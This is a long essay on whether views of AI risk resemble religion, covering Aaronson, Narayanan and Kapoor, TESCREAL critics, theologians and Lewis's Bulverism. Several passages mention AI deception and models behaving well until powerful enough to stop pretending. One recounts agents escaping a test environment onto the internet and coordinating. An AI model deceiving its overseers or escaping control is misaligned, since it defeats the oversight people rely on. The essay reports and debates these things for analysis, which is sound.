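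He is right that the questions are distinct. A virus can kill millions of people without thinking. But a description of how a machine works would matter if it revealed a limit on what the machine can do. If somebody proved that a program which predicts text cannot carry out a long plan, "it only predicts text" would be a serious argument against the catastrophe view. The people Aaronson mocks usually don't identify such a limit, but Farrell's doubts about intentions and present AI designs do bear on what machines will do. Whether a machine has "real" goals may be a matter for philosophers, but engineers can observe whether it keeps working towards a result when something gets in its way.

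In his talk, Aaronson uses "religion" mostly as a joke. He applies it to a slogan that people use to end a discussion. This resembles religion only in how people behave, and people use political slogans the same way. Andreessen used the word just as loosely to describe the opposing camp.

### The god of the gaps

Theologians use the phrase "god of the gaps" for a God whom believers invoke to explain whatever science can't yet explain, and who therefore shrinks as science advances. Aaronson applies the phrase to human beings in *We Are the God of the Gaps (a little poem)*. In the poem, once machines beat us at everything measurable, we will be left with "the ill-defined and unquantifiable", and we will keep the limits of our brains but "strategically redefine" them as strengths.

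In the talk, Aaronson describes how people have retreated to new tests as AI passed the old ones. People regarded chess as the height of human insight until the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world champion. They then said that everyone had known this would happen and that Go was a far deeper game. After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players, they moved on to the International Mathematical Olympiad. Aaronson had bet a friend $100 that AI would win gold there by 2026, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025.

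Generalising from these cases, he predicted that AI of the current kind will match or beat the best humans within years in any contest with suitably objective rules and enough examples of play, except contests designed to tell humans from machines. He joked about the "weasel phrases" in this thesis. The thesis covers only contests that people can score, which might not include everything we care about.

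People who use the poem against sceptics should notice the word "we" in its title, because Aaronson was not attacking anyone. In the talk he looks for something special in human beings himself, and finds it in the fact that they die and cannot be copied. A painter commits herself to one picture, whereas anybody can get another thousand from a machine by clicking a button. He admits that this standard is unfair to AI. When another writer asked GPT-3 to complete the poem, it produced a more familiar message about the wondrous human spirit that machines can never duplicate, which Aaronson found banal. But GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing, so its answer is some evidence of how common that belief is.

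Even so, retreating to a shorter list of things AI can't do has little to do with whether AI is dangerous. Someone can believe that no machine will ever write a great novel and still worry that one will shut down the power grid. The comparison with the god of the gaps bears on AI risk only when a person takes each remaining gap as proof that AI is safe. That reasoning is mistaken, because something can lack many human abilities and still be dangerous, as tigers are.

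### Why the fit is weaker

Dismissing AI risk resembles religion less than the other views do. A person who dismisses it expects the next few decades to resemble the last few. She doesn't promise paradise, foretell the end of the world, or claim that a chosen group will save the rest. Her view still resembles religion in that it comforts her and she refuses to consider evidence. But the same is true of a man who ignores a lump on his neck, and people would call that denial, not religion.

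Turing gives another reason to doubt the religious explanation. He considered arguments that machines can do many things but will never do X, such as fall in love or do something really new. He thought people mostly reached these conclusions by induction. They had seen thousands of machines, each clumsy and good for one purpose, and inferred that all machines must be like that. He compared them to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. This is an ordinary mistake that evidence can correct, just as meeting a French speaker can correct the children.

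A sceptic also has less to prove, because she can reject a forecast without making one. But she loses this advantage when she says that the danger obviously doesn't exist, since that is itself a confident forecast. Aaronson's reader defended this certainty by comparing it to his atheism. When a friend told him that people smarter than he was believed in gods, he remained certain that they were wrong. Aaronson replied that only a tiny minority of top scientists hold traditional religious beliefs, whereas worry about AI is common among experts, most of whom fall somewhere between full alarm and no concern. Expert opinion doesn't settle the matter, but it makes it hard to call the answer obvious.

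### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a sceptical theory specific enough to be proved wrong. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so they expect AI to have very large effects. But they expect these effects to take decades, and they think people can stay in control without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough.

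Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start to use the products, and finally organisations and laws change to suit them. A better model speeds up only the beginning of this process. For example, Epic, a company that makes software for hospitals, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the signs it relied on was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it was of little use to doctors who had not yet noticed the condition. Because such mistakes are harmful and hard to find, Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow adoption wherever lives are at stake.

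Adoption can also be slow where nobody is in danger. Factories gained little productivity from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because the gains came only when owners redesigned whole factories around the production line. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours. These figures are two years old, and faster adoption since then would count against the theory.

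Narayanan and Kapoor point out that their argument about safety is separate from their argument about slow adoption, so a reader can accept slow adoption and still be afraid. They see two ways to avoid losing control of AI. One is to prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power, and the other is to make sure that the aims of powerful systems match ours. People who fear superintelligence mostly think limiting its power is hopeless, so they work on its aims. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on limiting power, and they recommend audits, constant monitoring, automatic shut-offs, and giving each system access only to what it needs.

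Narayanan and Kapoor also answer the best-known story of disaster, in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up the whole world to make them. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it took this literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This is a good reply, but it covers only machines that fail openly. A harder case is a machine that behaves well until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor discuss this too, and note that researchers have already seen some deception in leading models. They call it "a mere engineering problem", and expect progress in AI to help people detect deception as well as making machines better at it. They have some reasons to expect this, but they could be wrong.

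In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". This is probably the easiest of their claims to challenge. When Mounk pressed Kaplan, he cited an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents got out of a closed test environment onto the internet and coordinated with one another. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that tests exist to reveal such behaviour before anyone relies on the systems. But these agents had already left the test environment, so at least one of the barriers the two recommend had failed.

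Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to dismissal when they call catastrophic misalignment (AI that causes a disaster by acting against its makers' or users' intentions) a "speculative" risk. They call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could find out. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2 percent chance of hitting the earth in 2032, but it was either on course or not, and more measurements settled the question. A 10 percent risk of nuclear war is different, because the future is open and no measurement will remove the uncertainty. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander's reply for the AI Futures Project, disputes six of their theses, including the idea that some risks can be classed as speculative and then given lower priority.

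Alexander has a point, since astronomers kept watching the asteroid even though its risk was speculative. If research can show whether a catastrophe is possible, that is a reason to do the research quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor partly agree, because they make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy. But they disagree with him about what governments should do in the meantime, because they fear that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would make its more ordinary dangers worse.

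Narayanan and Kapoor have also made predictions that could be shown to be wrong. They say AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple computer tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that humans evolved on the African savanna, where nothing rewarded the best possible forecasts, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant skilled teams with polls and software, not unaided brains, and that they think chance sets a limit such teams have nearly reached. A tournament between AI and a good team could test this. The prediction about persuasion is harder to test. They don't accept as evidence an experiment in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, because people often give to charity willingly. They were fair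 to say so beforehand, but the exclusion leaves room for argument about which sacrifices count.

Narayanan and Kapoor's guide of September 2025 makes their position harder to refute. They write that the core of their thesis is a general account of how technology affects society, not any of the specific effects, and that many readers will find it "almost tautological", but no evidence could count against a tautology. They add that a breakthrough announced tomorrow should not make anyone doubt the thesis, because it concerns the effects of AI and not its abilities. They apply this reasoning in both directions, although it sounds like an excuse prepared in advance. When people disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 came over to their side, Narayanan and Kapoor told these people that they had possibly misunderstood the thesis, whereas people in denial do not usually turn away support.

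They are less reassuring about adoption, the evidence that should matter most to them. They report that as more of this evidence comes out, each side seems to grow more certain of its own interpretation. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote in 2026 that their case "seems to fit much of the evidence before us". He lists bubbles, monopolies, lost jobs, a chaotic early period before safety rules, and an arms race between attack and defence as normal for a new technology. Because this list counts so many outcomes as normal, a good fit is weaker evidence for their case than it appears.

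The clearest test may come from AI that improves AI. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said they had hardly discussed this because outside obstacles would still limit what the improved systems could do. But they conceded in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if it happens. In August 2026 they published evidence from two case studies in "AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research", which they list among their technical work in *At a glance*. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation that will study, among other things, the prospects of such self-improvement. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be wrong, but they are now looking for evidence on a subject they had set aside, which is different from dismissing it.

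### The trouble with the word "denial"

Disagreeing does not clear a person of the charge of denial, because an honest sceptic and a person in denial would both disagree with the accuser. The journalist Casey Newton, quoted by Programmable Mutter, complained that commentators would twist themselves "into pretzels to deny that anything important was happening" with language models. If one of these commentators responds with a careful argument, Newton can dismiss it as more denial. Critics of psychoanalysis used to object to analysts who similarly treated a patient's rejection of their theory as a symptom.

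Aaronson's more recent writing also in effect treats doubt as denial, although he doesn't use the word. He compares accepting the coming "machine god" after the Navier–Stokes result to accepting Jesus after he has returned on a gleaming cloud, and calls it "the epistemic bare minimum". The comparison seems to imply that anyone who still has doubts has failed to see what is in front of them, and that their reasons hardly matter. Farrell's main complaint is that the metaphor leaves only the question of whether the god will be kind.

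Other critics also object more to the question than to the answer. According to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the real argument against the warnings concerns their framing, not their probabilities. The linguist Emily Bender complains there that the press ignores critics or puts them in a "sceptics box". Refusing a question can be evasion, but it can also be good thinking. Turing called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to deserve discussion and replaced it with the testable question of whether a computer could pass for a human in conversation. He predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 percent chance of telling the computer from the human after five minutes. Critics who think that talk of extinction is badly framed should also offer a better question, one whose answer would reveal any danger. Narayanan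 and Kapoor more or less do this when they ask how quickly people are handing important decisions to AI, and under what controls.

An accuser therefore needs some sign of denial besides disagreement. The best sign is that a person ignores evidence he had earlier agreed would count. Suppose a sceptic said in 2024 that he would start to worry if AI agents ever broke out of a test environment on their own. After the Hugging Face incident, he could reasonably start to worry or explain what he had overlooked when he set that condition. But if he carried on as before and claimed that he had always expected such an incident, the accuser could quote his 2024 statement without having to guess at his feelings.

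Aaronson's story about chess and Go is weaker evidence than this, because the people who stressed the importance of chess may not be the ones who later stressed the importance of Go. Narayanan and Kapoor also defend moving the goalposts. They compare researchers to climbers who reach what looked like the summit and find higher ground behind it. They say the Turing test guided the field for decades, and that people have seen how little it measured now that language models can arguably pass it. This defence is fair if sceptics who abandon a test can say what it failed to measure. Preferably, they should also name the next test before a machine passes it.

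Turing thought that people who relied on mathematical arguments against thinking machines would mostly accept his test as a basis for discussion, but that those who relied on the soul, or on hope, "would probably not be interested in any criteria". So it is worth asking sceptics what would change their minds. Even the reader who said he gave the warnings "no credence at all" had an answer, since he asked whether any experiments had shown that a scenario of doom was practically possible. He could reasonably say that the Hugging Face incident doesn't meet this demand, because the agents escaped from a test, which is not an attempt to destroy humanity. But if he saw the kind of evidence he asked for and behaved as though he had never asked, he would be in denial.

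## Critics who apply the charge to every camp

People who point out that the optimists sound religious usually hope that critics will drop the religion charge. Some critics agree about the optimists and press the charge harder, because they think the optimists and the frightened belong to one faith. Some of these critics conclude that the faith is false or dangerous, and others only that people should watch how it shapes their thinking.

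### The TESCREAL thesis

In 2023 Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of beliefs that they argue drives the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do whatever a human mind can. The letters stand for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The extropians were a 1990s community that discussed uploading minds and settling other planets. Singularitarians think the singularity would be good and want to help bring it about. Cosmists expect people to merge with technology. Longtermists hold that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

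*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, explains that Gebru and Torres trace the wish to build AGI to Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was an outspoken eugenicist.

Torres also compares the bundle to religion. They told Religion News Service that it offers immortality, a paradise without suffering and "a heaven in the literal heavens". They liken the singularity to the Rapture, visions of AI apocalypse to the final judgement, and the freezing of dead bodies for later revival to resurrection. Torres grew up evangelical, lost that faith, and turned to transhumanism, which filled "a religion-shaped hole". They now call themself an "ardent apostate" from the movement. This history gives Torres inside knowledge of both evangelicalism and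 transhumanism, though it may also make them quick to see religious doctrine elsewhere.

Torres calls the quarrel between the pessimists and the accelerationists a "clash of eschatologies" inside one secular religion. In Torres's account, many effective altruists think society is not ready for superintelligence and accelerationists think it is, but both want to settle space and build a civilisation across many galaxies. The two camps do have personal ties. Altman has said that Yudkowsky got "many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Many of Anthropic's founders and early funders had links to effective altruism. Yudkowsky wrote in 2000 that the singularity was good and that people should help bring it about. These facts are good evidence that the AI companies grew out of a particular movement, but much weaker evidence that the movement grew out of Christianity.

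Torres calls the promised utopia a "mirage", but their main conclusion is that the faith is dangerous. They think any attempt to reach the utopia will end in human extinction, and that even the best outcome of the race would leave our species "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". They have asked what believers would refuse to do to protect a paradise. This is a fair question for anyone who thinks that the stakes are unlimited and that ends justify means. Some atheist revolutionary parties have reasoned this way and Quakers do not, so the danger comes from the reasoning rather than from belief in God. A critic therefore has to show that people in the bundle reason this way, whether or not their beliefs resemble religion.

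Torres also holds the catastrophe view, at least as this debate usually defines it, since they expect the pursuit of advanced AI to destroy or disempower humanity. Like Yudkowsky, they support a moratorium on AI research. So a forecast that AI will end the human species can't be what makes someone a member of the faith, or Torres would still belong to it. The two differ in their hopes, since Yudkowsky would welcome a superintelligence that people knew how to control and Torres would not.

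One argument in the original paper does not depend on claims about eugenics or on AI researchers' religious beliefs. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), a summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres argue that nobody can safely build a system whose uses are undefined. Engineers can test a bridge against the loads it will carry, but they cannot do this for a machine meant to do everything. One could object that personal computers also have no defined use, but they do not pursue tasks by themselves.

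### Brennan's and Lazar's objections

Ozy Brennan, who has a stake in the matter as a member of the rationalist movement, grants part of the thesis. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* (2024), Brennan writes that Andreessen and Yudkowsky disagree about nearly everything, but that their disagreement depends on shared assumptions. Both think that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the most important technologies, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats. A medieval peasant who listened to both parties would notice that they agree about elections and free speech, and would need a name for what they share.

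Brennan complains that Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone in it. An effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting to live forever or leave the earth. Torres has said that effective altruists who care only about poverty or animals do not count as TESCREALists, which partly answers this complaint. But once people can accept some of the ideologies in the acronym and reject others, it is harder to describe them as sharing one religion with one paradise.

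By 2026 Brennan had a sharper objection, telling Religion News Service that Andreessen's forecast of an internet-sized impact sets him apart from the many safety advocates who think AI could kill everyone or make people immortal. Brennan called this "an important disagreement", and it is, because it concerns the transformation premise itself. But this reading is hard to reconcile with the 2024 essay, in which Andreessen shares the assumption that the future will get very strange very quickly. Even if the later reading is correct, it removes only Andreessen from the family, since Altman, Amodei and Musk all accept the premise.

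Brennan also denies that the shared outlook is as dangerous as Torres says. Most of the conduct Torres complains about is what every movement does, such as raising money and advising members on how to talk to journalists. The obvious counterexample is Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist who committed an enormous fraud. Brennan replies that the movement universally condemned him, though condemning a fraud afterwards is less reassuring than preventing it. Brennan also admits that rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on the conclusions of moral philosophy, and that this is where the danger comes from. Members talk of "getting off the crazy train", which means refusing to follow an argument once it demands something monstrous, but according to Brennan nobody can give a principled account of when to do so.

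Brennan is clearly right that people who think AI has a substantial chance of causing extinction don't need to count future people to worry about it. Torres accuses longtermists of caring more about trillions of possible people than about the eight billion alive now. But if the chance of extinction by AI is ten percent, which is below Hubinger's estimate, the expected number of deaths among people already alive is 800 million. Someone who puts the chance at one in a billion would expect eight deaths and would have to count future people to justify much concern. Brennan says that the people who worry about AI are not making that second argument, and that they disagree with Torres mainly about facts, such as how soon dangerous AI will arrive.

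The two also disagree about what extinction means. Torres counts it as extinction if digital or altered successors replace us. Brennan calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met", and thinks a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality might still be Brennan. If Brennan is right, Torres has mistaken a plan to help people survive for a plan to replace them. Philosophers have argued about personal identity for centuries, and calling either answer religious does not help to choose between them.

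Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, told Religion News Service that TESCREAL "is highly polemical" and ignores strands in the history of AI that do not fit the story. Torres answered that the concept is new, that more people are using it, and that whether it is polemical depends on the beholder. That reply does not address Lazar's point about history. Much of today's AI descends from early translation and speech recognition systems, which researchers built because people wanted translations and transcripts. The TESCREAL bundle may explain why some founders wanted AGI, but not how the field became able to attempt it.

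In The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026), Suzanne van Geuns, a scholar of religion, identifies a further weakness in the link to eugenics. She argues that eugenics was ordinary science in the early twentieth century, so a connection with it is too common to count as a special taint. Statistics developed alongside it. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem Verdon and Bayeslord borrowed, was a eugenicist, and medical researchers still use his methods to test whether drugs work. The blog post *Against TESCREALISM* makes a cruder version of the objection, that the method "proves too much" because anyone can discredit an idea by grouping it with bad ones. Gebru and Torres can reply that their set is not arbitrary, since the same people founded or joined several of the movements. That is a good reason to study the movements together, but each idea still has to be judged on its own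 merits.

### Denominations and technological salvation

Epstein, the humanist chaplain, agrees with Torres that the camps share a faith. He told Religion News Service that their quarrels are "internecine skirmishes" between "sects or denominations", and that each side is so confident in its view of AI that it thinks the view "justifies almost anything". The comparison suits people who disagree about how to handle superintelligence but agree that it will decide everything, since denominations can also disagree about salvation while sharing a saviour.

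Epstein's complaint is moral. He objects that fortunate people who could spend their lives caring for others try to escape death instead. He does not infer that the forecasts are false. He works as a kind of clergyman for people without a god, so he can hardly object to a belief because it gives people community and purpose. He grants that traditional religion can sometimes be delusional but says its stories can also have great beauty. His complaint fits Kurzweil and his pills much better than it fits someone who expects superintelligence to kill her and her children. It could still apply to her if her real hope were the immortality that a safe machine might bring, but a critic would have to show that she holds that hope.

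He also overstates his case when he calls Roko's Basilisk larger and more influential than Levandowski's church. The comparison treats both as communities of belief, but the Basilisk has no congregation. Yudkowsky banned the topic because it had psychologically harmed some readers. Religious leaders sometimes suppress frightening doctrines, but internet moderators also ban harmful topics, so the ban by itself doesn't make the Basilisk religious.

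The physicist and science writer Adam Becker comes closest to arguing that the belief is false. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes an "ideology of technological salvation". The theologian Ted Peters quotes Becker's summary in *Technological Salvation?* (2025), in which people align the AI, avert the apocalypse and leave technology to "handle the rest". Humanity then fills the cosmos, lives almost without limit and no longer needs politics. The summary covers both camps, because it starts with the alignment that pessimists call for and ends with the paradise that optimists expect.

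Becker argues that global warming, inequality and the threat of nuclear war are political problems, "of persuasion and justice and fairness", that no machine could remove by being clever. This argument does not rely on any resemblance to religion. He is right that a cure for war would have to change what governments do. But many problems are partly technical. Cheap solar panels make it easier for governments to agree about the climate, even though they do not make them agree. His argument therefore weakens the promise that AI will solve everything, but not the promise that it will cure cancer. It also does not weaken the claim that AI could kill us, since a machine could be lethal without understanding justice.

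Becker nevertheless extends the charge to Yudkowsky and Soares. Writing in *The Atlantic*, he said that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* shares the "fantasy of oversimplified technological salvation" that technology executives preach, and that people who predict destruction "serve the same interests" as those who predict paradise. Russell P. Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago, cites this argument and agrees with it in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Johnson thinks frightening stories make a technology look powerful and inevitable. His best example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth several times, apparently to make viewers want one. Yudkowsky's influence on Altman is stronger evidence, because a warning about AI seems to have helped start OpenAI.

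Yudkowsky and Soares ask governments to stop the technology, and no AI company would profit from that. A warning can also be correct no matter who benefits from it, just as reports of burglary can be true even though they help companies sell locks. Johnson compares Yudkowsky and Soares to the prophet Jonah, whose threats only made his listeners more devoted. In the Bible, the people of Nineveh changed their ways after Jonah's warning and God spared the city. Yudkowsky likewise wants people to heed his warning and avert the disaster.

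Johnson makes a more interesting comparison with some Christians who greet signs of the end "with a certain grim satisfaction", because the end confirms that they are on the side of a mighty God. He sees something similar in talk of AI doom, since some of us may escape if we align the machine. A pessimist may enjoy being proved right, especially if she thinks she knows the way out. But the Christians Johnson describes expect God to save them, while Yudkowsky expects to die with everybody else.

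### Vigilance instead of dismissal

Moynihan takes a middle position. Like Torres, he finds theology in both camps, but he draws on much older examples. The Brethren of the Free Spirit, a medieval group, thought they could become divine by throwing off every moral restraint, and Moynihan calls them the accelerationists of their day. The worry about unaligned machines reminds him of theologians such as William of Ockham, who asked what an all-powerful God could do if nothing bound him to act as he normally does. They distinguished God's "ordered" power, which respects morality and natural law, from his "absolute" power, which need not. Moynihan compares these to aligned and unaligned superintelligence.

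The parallel with Ockham is close, but people might arrive at the question without any medieval influence, since anyone who imagines an agent much stronger than herself will soon wonder what it could do if it chose. Some of Moynihan's other material is weaker. He observes that the Greek words for "perfect" and "end" are related, and suggests that this helped to tie the perfection of mind to the end of humanity. Even if it did so for ancient philosophers, it doesn't explain why engineers who write in English would connect the two.

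Moynihan's most useful contribution is to separate *extinction* from *apocalypse*. An apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, because God judges the wicked and rewards the faithful. Extinction ends that order, because everybody who cares about right and wrong disappears while the physical universe continues. Like Hughes and Anders, Moynihan considers extinction a modern idea, and he adds that writers who stressed its continuity with older doctrines overlooked what was new in it. The distinction counts against Torres's comparison of AI doom with the final judgement, because a machine that turned the earth into paperclips would kill saints and murderers alike without judging them.

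Moynihan does not think the difference clears people who fear extinction of the charge. Bertrand Russell was an atheist, yet he wrote with great feeling about how the heat death of the universe would erase everything people had done. Moynihan suspects that people feel robbed of eternity only if part of them expected to have it. The same could be true of someone who grieves for the trillions of people who may never live among the stars. Moynihan also sees an old religious idea in the hope of filling the universe with minds. Believers once assumed that God had made the cosmos as full of life as possible. Astronomers have found no sign of other minds, so some people now treat filling the cosmos as a task.

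Moynihan infers that we should be "thoughtfully vigilant". He warns that people who inherit the expectation that history will end in a perfect state may hurry to fix the values of a superintelligence permanently. He thinks alignment should leave later generations free to change their minds, and that people should aim for a world that is "survivable rather than solved". This advice applies equally to a pessimist with a plan for perfect alignment and to an optimist who thinks AI will settle every argument. It is also good advice apart from any theology, because it helps people avoid mistakes that nobody can undo. The resemblance critique does no harm here, because Moynihan uses the religious echo to decide where to look and then gives an ordinary argument about what he finds.

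### AI as an idol

Churches have accused AI enthusiasts of something close to false religion, without implying that religion itself is false. *Antiqua et nova*, a document on AI that the Vatican issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, says that putting something people have made in the place of God "is idolatry, a practice Scripture explicitly warns against" (quoted in Peters). It cites the story of the golden calf, among other passages. The Vatican was not condemning the technology itself, and Peters notes that Francis's church encouraged science as a way of working with God.

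Francis's successor, Leo XIV, chose his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had answered the first industrial revolution with the letter *Rerum Novarum*, and Leo XIV said he faced another. He signed his first encyclical, a formal letter on Catholic teaching, on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In it he criticises transhumanism and posthumanism, and argues that people fulfil their potential in Christ and the church, as The Pillar's *‘Magnifica humanitas’* explains. This is a charge of false salvation, because Leo thinks people are looking for fulfilment in the wrong place.

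Leo also makes claims that a nonbeliever can assess. In the passages in Engadget's *Pope Leo calls for AI to serve humanity and not concentrate power*, he says that AI systems imitate some functions of human intelligence but have no experiences, body or conscience. He asks governments to keep weapons under human control and stop wealth from becoming more concentrated. He does not regard AI as an enemy of humanity, and he presented the letter alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, which Torres calls "essentially an EA company". If Torres is right about Anthropic, the pope discussed policy with the public alongside a leading member of a rival faith.

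The charge of idolatry fits some camps better than others. It fits Levandowski, who wanted people to worship a machine, and anyone who expects from AI what Christians expect from God. Someone who fears a machine and wants governments to forbid it is not worshipping it. She might even find support in the old warnings against idols, since she too thinks people are about to trust something they have made and will regret it. A theologian could answer that she still credits the machine with godlike power, but he would then have to show that it cannot have that power, and Leo's remark that AI feels nothing would not show this.

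### When the critic does not think religion is an error

Church critics, like the Christian writer at Blaze Media, cannot fault a belief merely for being religious. The Pentecostal pastor Barbara Reynolds, whom Peters cites, warns that AI could become a "techno-messiah", but she is a millennialist herself and expects a real messiah. She shares the hope for a perfect age but objects to placing it in AI, so she must explain why Christ deserves a trust that AI does not.

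Her explanation will include claims about God that an atheist rejects, so she has more to prove than Becker. But her position is more honest in one way, because she says openly what she thinks people should trust. It also leads her to ask the optimists a better question, which is whether a machine deserves someone's trust. That depends on what the machine can do and who controls it, and people can investigate both. Becker and Peters reach nearly the same practical conclusion from opposite starting points, because both think technology cannot repair human selfishness. Peters explains this with a doctrine of sin and Becker only with history, but the history would be enough to persuade a reader who had never heard of the doctrine.

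Van Geuns, unlike Reynolds, does not argue from her own faith. She says that scholars of religion learn early that trying to rescue dupes "usually obscures more than it reveals", and she thinks Torres makes this mistake. For her, "secular religion" is "not a gotcha but a guidepost" to where people are claiming that one age is giving way to the next. In 1904 Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", hoped that eugenics would become "an orthodox religious tenet of the future". He wanted science to take over the authority that religion had held over marriage and the state, and was not admitting an error by describing eugenics in religious terms.

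Van Geuns finds a similar handover in Altman's account of AI, where he thanks "parents and grandparents" for the "scaffolding" on which the new age will stand. In her reading, this turns everything people have written and drawn into raw material, which companies use to train their models before renting the resulting intelligence back to the public by subscription. So she asks who owned the inheritance before the new age and who will own it afterwards, questions that a critic focused on exposing a delusion might not think to ask.

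Van Geuns is less reliable on what the optimists believe. She writes that the people who sell the new age are sure we have "everything to gain and nothing to lose", and she counts Amodei among those who agree. But both Amodei and Altman have warned of disaster. Her question about ownership doesn't depend on this mistake. It would be worth asking even if AI turned out no more remarkable than the internet, and we couldn't tell from the answer whether superintelligence is coming.

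## Whether equal resemblance cancels the critique

Torres and Epstein think that the people who fear AI and the people who expect paradise from it share one faith. Members of either camp could find this reassuring. If everybody in the debate resembles a religious believer, the resemblance gives nobody a reason to prefer one forecast to another, and the quarrel about cults was a waste of time. This is the most ambitious form of the symmetry objection, and it amounts to a short argument:

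1. Resemblance to religion lowers the credibility of a claim.
2. The rival claims about AI resemble religion equally.
3. Therefore the resemblance critique leaves the relative standing of the rival claims unchanged.

Someone who uses this *cancellation argument* doesn't have to believe its opening premise. She can borrow the premise from the critic to show that it doesn't help his case. But the conclusion follows only if equal resemblance lowers the credibility of every claim in the same proportion and the list of rival claims is complete.

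### Does resemblance lower credibility?

In *God in the Dock*, the Christian apologist C. S. Lewis attacked a habit very like the resemblance critique, which was to assume that an opponent is wrong and then explain how he came to be wrong. Lewis called this *Bulverism*, after an imaginary boy named Ezekiel Bulver who hears his father say that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. His mother replies, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver concludes that he never needs to refute anybody. Lewis had in mind Freudians, who might say that people admire Elizabeth I because they have a mother-complex, and Marxists, who might say that the middle class admires freedom because freedom makes it rich.

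Lewis thought that people who dismiss a belief by pointing to hidden motives should answer two questions. Do such motives taint all thoughts, or only some? And does the taint make a thought untrue? If all thoughts are tainted and the taint makes them untrue, then the theories of Freud and Marx are untrue as well. If the taint does not make a thought untrue, pointing it out does not count against the opponent's view. So the critic has to say that only some thoughts are tainted, and then find out which. Lewis thought the critic could not do this by studying the thinker's wishes. Suppose Lewis does his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. You may suspect wishful thinking, but you can only find out by checking the sum yourself. If the sum is right, his wishes don't matter, and if it is wrong, they may explain the error only after you have found it.

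If Lewis is right, the opening premise of the cancellation argument is false, and the critic and the person who answers him in kind are both wasting their time. But the bank balance is a convenient example because anyone can add up the figures. Suppose you can't see the accounts and have to decide tonight whether to lend the man money. If he had announced a large balance every month for ten years and been overdrawn each time, his record wouldn't prove this month's figure wrong, but a sensible lender would give it little weight. Most readers are in the lender's position about AI, since they depend on what other people say about it.

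Lewis also claimed that a belief is worthless if causes alone, meaning mindless events rather than reasons, can account for it. David Bloor of the University of Edinburgh, who named the "Strong Programme" in the sociology of science, worked from a very different assumption. According to the course notes *SOCI 325*, he required in 1976 that a study of knowledge look for what causes people to believe things, be impartial between true and false beliefs, explain both by the same types of cause, and apply its explanations to itself.

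Many people took this principle of symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally good. In Briatte's *Interview with David Bloor* (2007), Bloor calls that reading a fantasy of his critics. He asked for "equal curiosity" about true and false beliefs, and he points out that this makes sense only if some beliefs are true and others false. He also rejects the idea that evidence has no influence on scientists, and says that social causes work alongside other kinds.

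A critic cannot show that a belief is false by finding its cause, because true beliefs have causes too. People trust a thermometer's reading because the temperature causes it. A cause undermines a belief if it would have produced the same belief even if the facts had been different. If a woman fears AI only because she longs to belong to a small group that sees the truth, she would fear it however safe it was, so her fear is not evidence about AI. But she may also have read the technical papers, so a critic who discovers the longing still has to show that it is the only reason for her fear.

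Even if he shows this, he has only removed one piece of evidence. The claim is then as credible as it would have been if she had said nothing. The lender who learns to ignore his friend's announcements has not learned that his friend is poor. So the opening premise holds only in a weaker form. Resemblance to religion lowers a claim's credibility only for people who would otherwise have taken the believers' word for it, and only so far as it suggests that the believers would have said the same thing whatever the facts were.

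### Do the rivals resemble religion equally?

The three views don't resemble religion equally if resemblance means fitting one of the tighter templates. Those templates fit the abundance view fairly well, the catastrophe view badly and the ordinary-technology view hardly at all. The camps may resemble religion equally in their conduct, but nobody has collected the dated forecasts that would settle it.

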